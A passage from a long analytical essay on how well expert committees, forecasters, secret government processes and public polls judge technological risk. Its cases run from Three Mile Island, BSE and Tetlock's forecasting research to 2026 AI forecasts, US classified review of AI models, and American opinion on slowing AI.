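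American commercial reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by then. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by that date was about 2%. At ten times that rate, it was about 20%. One accident is not enough to establish which rate was right, but this one was about nine times as likely under the higher rate.

Rasmussen's team did better at identifying how accidents happen. It had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed much of the risk, while regulators had concentrated on large broken pipes. Both a small leak and operators' mistakes played a part at Three Mile Island. Little radiation escaped, which fitted the team's view that most meltdowns would kill few people. Like the Asilomar organisers, the team left out deliberate harm, in this case sabotage.

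### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Two years later the government asked a working party of four scientists to advise on it. The Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood led the group, and the other members were a virologist, a neurologist and a vet. None specialised in this family of diseases, and they had no obvious financial interest in beef. The Ministry of Agriculture, which helped to run the working party, was responsible for both farmers' prosperity and food safety.

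Southwood's group based its judgement on scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for centuries without apparent harm to people. In February 1989 the group concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new human brain disease, which has killed 178 people in Britain.

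A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips found in 2000 that ministers and officials had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote, but that their campaign to reassure the public was a mistake. For years they had cited Southwood's conclusion as if it settled the matter, without his warning about what would follow if it was wrong. New evidence should have prompted a review. In 1990, for example, a pet cat developed a similar disease, which suggested that BSE might cross between species.

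The government was also more cautious than its advisers in one respect. Southwood's group had recommended keeping the riskiest cattle organs out of baby food, and in November 1989 ministers banned them from all human food. The ban probably saved lives, even though slaughterhouses did not follow it properly.

### Two flu papers

In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether journals should publish the work. In December, the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

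The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers and new information, including evidence that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed. This time it voted unanimously to publish one paper and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing the second paper, complained that the organisers had arranged a one-sided agenda. Most board members were scientists. The NIH, which had funded both experiments, also ran the board, so it had an interest in the outcome.

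Nobody is known to have misused the papers. That is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because even reckless publication would usually not lead to an attack. The board also considered the work only after the teams had created the viruses, so it could not advise whether the experiments were worth the risk of an accident.

### Tetlock's forecasters

Committees rarely give forecasts precise enough to score, so the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts on politics and economics for numerical probabilities, collecting about 28,000 forecasts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were no more accurate about their own regions than well-read outsiders. About 15% of the events that experts called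 impossible or nearly impossible happened.

Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combined many ideas "foxes", and he found that the foxes forecast better. Experts whom journalists often quoted tended to forecast worse than obscure ones. These findings give some support to critics who distrust a chief executive's confidence, since investors and journalists may reward a hedgehog's boldness.

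Tetlock later helped run a project that entered a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. The best 2% of its thousands of volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, stayed accurate from year to year. Training, teamwork and regular scoring also improved forecasts. But most of the questions resolved within about a year, and the experts in Tetlock's earlier research were less accurate the further ahead they looked.

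### Specialists and superforecasters on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. Their estimates for human extinction from AI were 3% and 0.4%.

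*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's forecasts much, even though the organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments. A follow-up project asked both sceptics and people worried about AI to look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring their views together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by about 1 point.

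By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses those 38. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
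| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The typical superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the typical specialist expected it in 2030, so their forecasts were about ten and five years too late. Three of the four questions concern language models' test scores, so the four results are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

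Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, because the specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

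Educated members of the public were much less accurate than either the superforecasters or the specialists, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. This is good evidence for the defenders' claim that knowledge and skill matter. But individual superforecasters and specialists were less accurate than a rule that extended current trends, and taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing one group over the other.

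The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so these scores do not show who is right about catastrophe. For example, a forecaster can correctly predict a model's test score and still be wrong about whether people will control it.

### Scores from 2026

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this forecast with OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that AI had solved one of the seven. In the summer of 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey, asked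 for the chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help solve one. The median expert answer was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

Software forecasts were also too low. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how long a task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would take. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. Before the survey closed in May, a new model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

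Specialists may learn from forecasting mistakes faster than superforecasters do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated AI systems' test scores by more than any other group. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

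Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the predictions of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals worried about catastrophe. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five tests. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk to "high", which it did, and they overestimated public concern about AI threefold.

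The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised that to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they published the figures behind their estimate.

Todd judges that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. This supports the defenders, because it suggests that the people in charge have understood the pace of AI better than most outsiders. But Todd's comparison is informal, and leaders who always predict fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast. They also have inside information and can direct money towards making their forecasts come true. Their forecasts of progress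 don't test their judgement of danger, and they have an interest in believing that their own safeguards will work.

### How experts disagree now

A Delphi study collects experts' judgements anonymously over several rounds, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be by 2030. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

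The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%, and put the centralisation of power at 18%. They estimated that sensible, affordable precautions would reduce the risk from races between developers from about 17% to 7%, but the risk from the centralisation of power only to 11%. One expert argued that the centralisation of power is difficult to reverse by technical means alone because those who build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

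These percentages are averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert for their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. Many experts volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, and each rated only risks in their own field, so these experts may be unusually worried. They also saw one another's answers, which made their judgements less independent. By the reasoning of the jury theorem, any agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence.

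LEAP's forecasts are hard to reconcile with these. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in mid-2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. If it happened, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. These answers imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for one kind of risk alone, with a much higher threshold for deaths. Part of the gap may be because the Delphi definition included other harms, and because averages run higher than medians when a few people give very large numbers, but the two groups probably also disagree.

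The definition of catastrophe matters even more, because a headline about a "10% risk of catastrophe" could mean a $100 billion loss or hundreds of millions of deaths. LEAP's median expert puts the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and at 0.08% and 2% if progress is slow.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, was prepared for governments by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It gives no single probability that people will lose control of AI, because experts' views range from dismissing the idea to thinking it likely enough to deserve serious attention. According to the report, existing systems lacked the abilities such a loss would require but were improving in relevant ways. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early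 may choose useless measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

More information may not end the disagreement among experts soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The choice of experts can therefore largely determine the advice, so a leader who picks advisers from one school of thought may mistake their agreement for a consensus among experts generally.

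### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

These four famous cases (one false alarm, two misses and an unknown) can't show how often expert committees fail, because thousands of other committees have correctly approved a food additive or a bridge design without attracting attention. A fair estimate would need a full list of committees, drawn up before anyone looked at the results.

Successful warnings can also look like false alarms. If a committee predicts an accident and engineers then fix the fault, no accident happens. The Delphi estimates have this problem because the higher ones assume that nobody takes new precautions. If governments do act and the predicted harms have not occurred by 2030, nobody will be able to tell whether those estimates were too high.

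Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score because so few of the disasters happen. Suppose a committee reviews 50 technologies and gives each a 1% chance of disaster. If it is right, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is about 61%. If the true risk is 3% each, the chance is still about 22%. So if no disaster occurred, that would be weak evidence that the committee had not understated the risk threefold. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are lacking.

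A forecasting question with a deadline can still exclude important events. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its export-control order suspending foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

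### Advisers and the people who decide

The record of expert committees is only indirect evidence about the leaders of AI labs, because leaders can ignore good advice or make up for a committee's mistakes. Truman overruled his scientific advisers on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. British ministers accepted the Southwood committee's conclusion that BSE was unlikely to harm people, but left out its warning that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. They then went beyond its advice by banning certain cattle organs from all human food.

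Committees also put their reasoning on record, which a chief executive may not have to do. Rasmussen's team published its calculations, so Lewis's group could find the faults in them. Southwood's group put its doubts in writing, so Phillips could show that officials had ignored them. If a lab makes a similar judgement in a private meeting, outsiders have nothing to check. The good work of expert committees is therefore a reason to want one that can examine the labs' evidence and publish its findings, but not a reason to trust executives who decide without one.

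Phillips's findings also suggest that advice should have an expiry date. Ministers relied on a judgement from 1989 for seven years, while the evidence behind it changed. AI forecasts can go out of date within weeks, as LEAP's did in May 2026, so a committee that cleared a model in January might need to review it again by the summer.

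## The record of secrecy in state decisions about technology

Outsiders can find mistakes in an expert committee's written reasoning only if they can read it. When a government classifies the evidence for a decision, only a small group can check whether the decision was sound. Some facts about powerful technologies are dangerous to publish, but officials have also used secrecy to hide mistakes.

### How classification narrows a decision

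The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage officials expect its disclosure to cause. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, which requires a background check, and the officials who control the document must agree that the person has a "need to know". Officials put the most sensitive material in compartments with separate lists of readers, so even someone with a top secret clearance may not know that a compartment exists.

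Secrecy rules also limit who can object. A scientist who would spot a flaw may never hear of the question. A cleared official with doubts can't ask an outside colleague to check the reasoning, and risks prison by telling a journalist. Errors therefore tend to surface late, often after the decision.

Suppose each person who reads a plan has a 5% chance of noticing a serious mistake and a 0.5% chance of leaking the plan. With 10 readers, there is a 40% chance that someone notices the mistake and a 5% chance of a leak. With 100 readers, the chances are 99% and 39%. Adding readers makes both more likely, so the right number of readers depends on whether a mistake or a leak would do more harm. These figures are invented and assume that readers act independently.

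In 1997 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that secrecy is a form of regulation. Unlike ordinary rules about what citizens may do, which they can read, secrecy limits what citizens may know, and they usually can't tell what officials are keeping from them. Officials classified information as top secret nearly 400,000 times in 1995 alone. The commission thought this excess also weakened protection, because people stop respecting classification markings when they are overused. Its members were unanimous and included a recent head of the CIA, so hostility to intelligence work does not explain the conclusion. They recommended a law under which most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them, but Congress never passed it.

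Moynihan also worried that secret information crowds out better public information. About a year before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the pollster Lloyd Free surveyed about 1,000 Cubans in towns and cities and found strong support for Castro. Anyone could read the results, but the CIA's planners seem to have ignored them.

### Government access to unreleased models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a partly classified system for reviewing AI models. Agencies measure models' hacking abilities with a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the developer and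 the government choose together.

Officials may share test results with developers and researchers, but most lab employees have no clearance and cannot see how the classified test works. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon might not reach it.

At about the same time, the Trump administration reportedly told the federal body that evaluates AI models to stop publishing its findings on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

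The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records a month later. It complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

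The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had agreed in September to a process for handling the request, but then refused to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 withheld records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. For the framework, officials cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

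Some of this secrecy is defensible. A developer who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of trusted partners might help hackers choose targets. Protect Democracy also requested a statement of the framework's legal basis, and it is much harder to see how an enemy could use that.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system licensing in practice. Conner makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he relies on the sequence of events. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release. Conner argues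 that these steps together created a licence, though no single step did.

The Center for American Progress is an advocacy organisation that opposes much of Trump's agenda, although Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Independent reporting by VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also describes secrecy. He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime". He is not writing as a critic, since he considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart.

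Lawyers at Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute. But a company that complies with a request has no order to challenge in court, and a company that fears export controls has a reason to comply. Calling the system voluntary may therefore make the courts a weaker check.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. The institute publishes some of its findings but can't block a release, so its influence depends on access that American companies or officials could withdraw.

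China's internet regulator publishes lists of the generative AI services it has registered, but not the test results behind the registrations. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry's system passed these reports to bodies connected with Chinese intelligence. A rule that tells a government about flaws first can therefore help attackers as well as defenders.

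### The cryptography findings of 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting one of its models' results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers could read the papers, and a panel of them soon concluded that the new attack described there did not break American standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, reported this in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

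In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they had used and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

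Outsiders could not resolve the contradictions that followed. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, had said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but not immediate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

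Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). Confirmation from specialists outside the United States is useful, but the agency is part of British intelligence, which works closely with the NSA. Other cryptographers still cannot check the discovery.

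The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, Google has paused too, and Anthropic's work has been on hold since October. The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers, a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limits on what the labs' customers can do. These details come from two unnamed people, and VandeHei could not establish whether every lab had paused. The labs do not mention a pause in their joint statement.

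The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. The labs cited her argument in their statement, but Altman said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees it. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. By some estimates, Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones.

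The strength of Goldwasser's argument depends on how close others are to the same discovery. A long pause mostly takes time away from defenders if rivals are three months behind, but if rivals are ten years behind, it harms defenders less and reduces the chance that a spy steals the result. GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, once had a lead of several years. In the early 1970s, its researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. Americans independently published the main ideas in 1976 and 1977, about six to seven years after the British work began, and Britain acknowledged its discovery only in 1997.

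The NSA's two jobs also conflict, because a flaw that threatens American systems may let the agency read foreign messages. According to The Washington Post, the agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to disrupt British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An earlier warning from the NSA would have given them more time to do so.

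In the 2026 case, it was reasonable to withhold the methods because organisations had not yet replaced the affected systems, but withholding the dates is harder to justify. VandeHei writes that the labs and officials had been discussing the problem since the summer, but the public warning came in December. Without the dates, outsiders cannot judge whether officials needed those months to prepare or left defenders uninformed for too long.

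### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The Atomic Energy Commission shows the danger of letting an agency control evidence of its own mistakes. It tested nuclear weapons in the air over Nevada from 1951 and was also the main official source on whether the fallout was safe. After fallout fogged film in New York State, the Commission agreed to warn photographic companies before tests, but it gave no such warning to families whose children drank milk from cows that grazed on contaminated pastures.

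Much of the danger to those children came from radioactive iodine, which cows take in with grass and pass into their milk, and which then collects in the thyroid gland of anyone who drinks it. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so parents could have greatly reduced the dose by using powdered or stored milk for a few weeks. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada fallout would eventually cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers. The range is wide because doses are hard to reconstruct decades later.

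Some of the secrecy had a purpose, because a detailed analysis of fallout can help a rival work out a bomb's design. But the Soviet Union would have learned almost nothing from advice about milk. Minutes that became public in the late 1970s suggest a different motive. At a February 1955 meeting, commissioner Thomas Murray said nothing must interfere with that year's tests.

Outsiders produced much of the evidence that fallout from nuclear tests was dangerous. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth and measured the radioactive strontium in them. Their work helped build support for the 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. But some evidence came from inside the Atomic Energy Commission, where the scientist Harold Knapp calculated that children near the tests had received much higher doses from milk than official figures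 implied. His superiors resisted publication but released a version in 1963, too late to protect those children.

### Intelligence on Iraqi weapons

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

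Some specialists had doubted the nuclear evidence against Iraq. Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes it had tried to buy were for rockets, not for enriching uranium. The classified assessment that Congress saw in October 2002 included their dissent. The version the CIA published that month left out many of the expressions of doubt and the names of the agencies that disagreed, which made the case seem more certain to the public.

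Congress made little use of its access to the classified assessment. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary. One of them was Bob Graham, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose Democratic members had pressed for the assessment. Graham voted against authorizing the Iraq war, but the Senate approved it by 77 votes to 23.

Britain's Butler inquiry found an even clearer case of classification preventing an expert from examining evidence. Brian Jones, who led the government's chemical weapons analysts, thought a public dossier overstated the evidence. His superiors overruled him because of a new intelligence report that he and his staff were not allowed to see. British intelligence withdrew the report in 2003 as unreliable. If Jones's team had seen it, they might have noticed its weaknesses before the dossier appeared.

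Wider access quickly exposed one error. In February 2003 the United States gave international nuclear inspectors documents that seemed to show Iraq seeking uranium from Niger. Within about a month the inspectors announced the documents were forgeries.

Secrecy was not the main cause of the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, however. The 2005 commission blamed poor sources and analysts' assumptions. Iraq had hidden weapons before, and other governments' intelligence services also believed it still had some. Publishing all the evidence would have endangered informants and might not have changed many minds, but showing it to more experts with security clearances, and publishing their disagreements, would have been much less risky.

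### When secrecy helps

The best argument for secrecy is that some details directly help attackers. But people can debate whether a government should build a bomb or continue the research without knowing the bomb's design or the details of an unrepaired weakness. Officials can usually withhold those details and still disclose what the debate requires. Anthropic and OpenAI partly did this when they disclosed that weaknesses existed but not how to exploit them.

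Surprise can also depend on secrecy. During the Second World War the Allies read many German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine, and Germany could have changed its codes if it had learned this. But this reason for secrecy ends when the operation does, and Britain kept the codebreaking secret for almost thirty years after the war. Secrecy can help in negotiations too. Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey helped end the Cuban missile crisis, but because the public didn't know about it, they drew a false lesson about the value of refusing to compromise.

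Defenders of secrecy also argue that advisers speak more freely in private, and the US Federal Reserve offers unusually good evidence. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to openly disagree with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found that less experienced members conformed more, but these members came better prepared, discussed more topics and influenced later debate more.

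Publicity can therefore make committee members less frank but better prepared. The committee dealt with interest rates, not weapons, and other things changed in the 1990s, so the results may not fully apply to AI. They are still a reason to release minutes after a delay instead of keeping them secret forever.

### Overseers with clearance

A government can also let independent people see secret evidence without publishing it. The best statistics on how often such people change a decision come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide in secret whether the US government may spy on suspected foreign agents. From 1979 to 2012 the court denied 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. That figure understates how often the court changed a decision, because it leaves out applications that judges made the government change. In 2017, when fuller figures were available, the court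 handled 1,614 applications as follows.

| Result | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted without change | 1,147 | 71% |
| Modified | 391 | 24% |
| Denied in part | 50 | 3% |
| Denied in full | 26 | 2% |

The court therefore changed or refused 29% of applications that year. Some of the changes may have been minor, and the government may drop weak applications before judges see them, so neither figure fully measures the court's influence.

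Judges can still miss errors when they hear only from the government. In one case, judges approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal investigator with access to the files, found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. The FBI then changed its procedures. Inspectors general can expose failures, but they cannot order an agency to fix them, and presidents can try to remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

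The congressional intelligence committees sometimes change secret decisions, though nobody publishes a count of how often. According to press reports in 1983, the Reagan administration dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after committee members objected. But members depend on the agencies for information, and usually can't tell the public or most colleagues what worries them. Starting in 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying what the interpretation was.

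Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 that the agency was using that law to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The surveillance court had repeatedly approved the programme. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had clearance, reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board's access let it test a claim that outsiders could not, but the programme changed only after the leak made it a public issue. In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without enough members to act.

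For AI, a similar board could review the classified tests and the models that officials delay. Its members would need technical skill, protection from dismissal and the right to report objections to Congress. Neither the NSA nor the labs should choose the members. If the board reviewed only papers the NSA selected, it would have the same weakness as the court in the Page case.

Releasing records after a delay can help later governments learn from a mistake but usually comes too late to stop it. American rules generally declassify historically valuable records after 25 years. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records on AI testing keep their value for only weeks. Different delays would suit different facts. Officials could immediately publish the legal basis for reviewing models, publish a test once they had replaced it, and publish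 the details of a cryptographic weakness once most organisations had stopped using the affected systems.

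## Surveys and trials of public input into AI decisions

An overseer with a security clearance can check a secret decision about AI, but finding out how much risk the public would accept requires asking people. Pollsters can ask quickly and cheaply, while other researchers first give people time, information and a chance to debate the issue.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want slower AI development and outside rules. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% think too slowly. The pollster, AP-NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 from a panel it recruits at random.

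In the same week, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. The sample was 1,202 adults, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

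Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause on both AI development and data centre construction. Some of the 63% may mainly dislike data centres. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% said they would oppose a data centre in their own community.

These polls followed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the lab leaders' calls for a slowdown, but these events do not fully explain the results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters already preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

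People agree much less about who should be in charge. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters of both parties wanted the public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide AI's future. A group founded by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned that poll, and few people would choose billionaires over the public. People leaned towards experts when they had more options. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked who should determine the development of very advanced AI. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and AI companies came fourth. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

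### Surveys in other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea. A 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos found that 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese respondents were mostly urban and well connected, so the real gap may be smaller.

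Support for outside control is common even where people are less worried. A 2025 survey of about 3,500 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product. A majority of people worldwide might support such a power, but an American majority for slowing down AI is not evidence of a worldwide majority for doing so.

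### What a poll cannot settle

Respondents will give opinions on subjects they know nothing about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and about a third offered an opinion. Most people have heard of AI, but few could say what an independent safety standard would test. Using AI may not help much. A Rutgers University researcher quoted in the university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that use seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

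Small changes in a question's wording can affect poll results more than sampling error does. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Both results can be accurate, since people can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely, but a campaigner could cite either as what the public believes.

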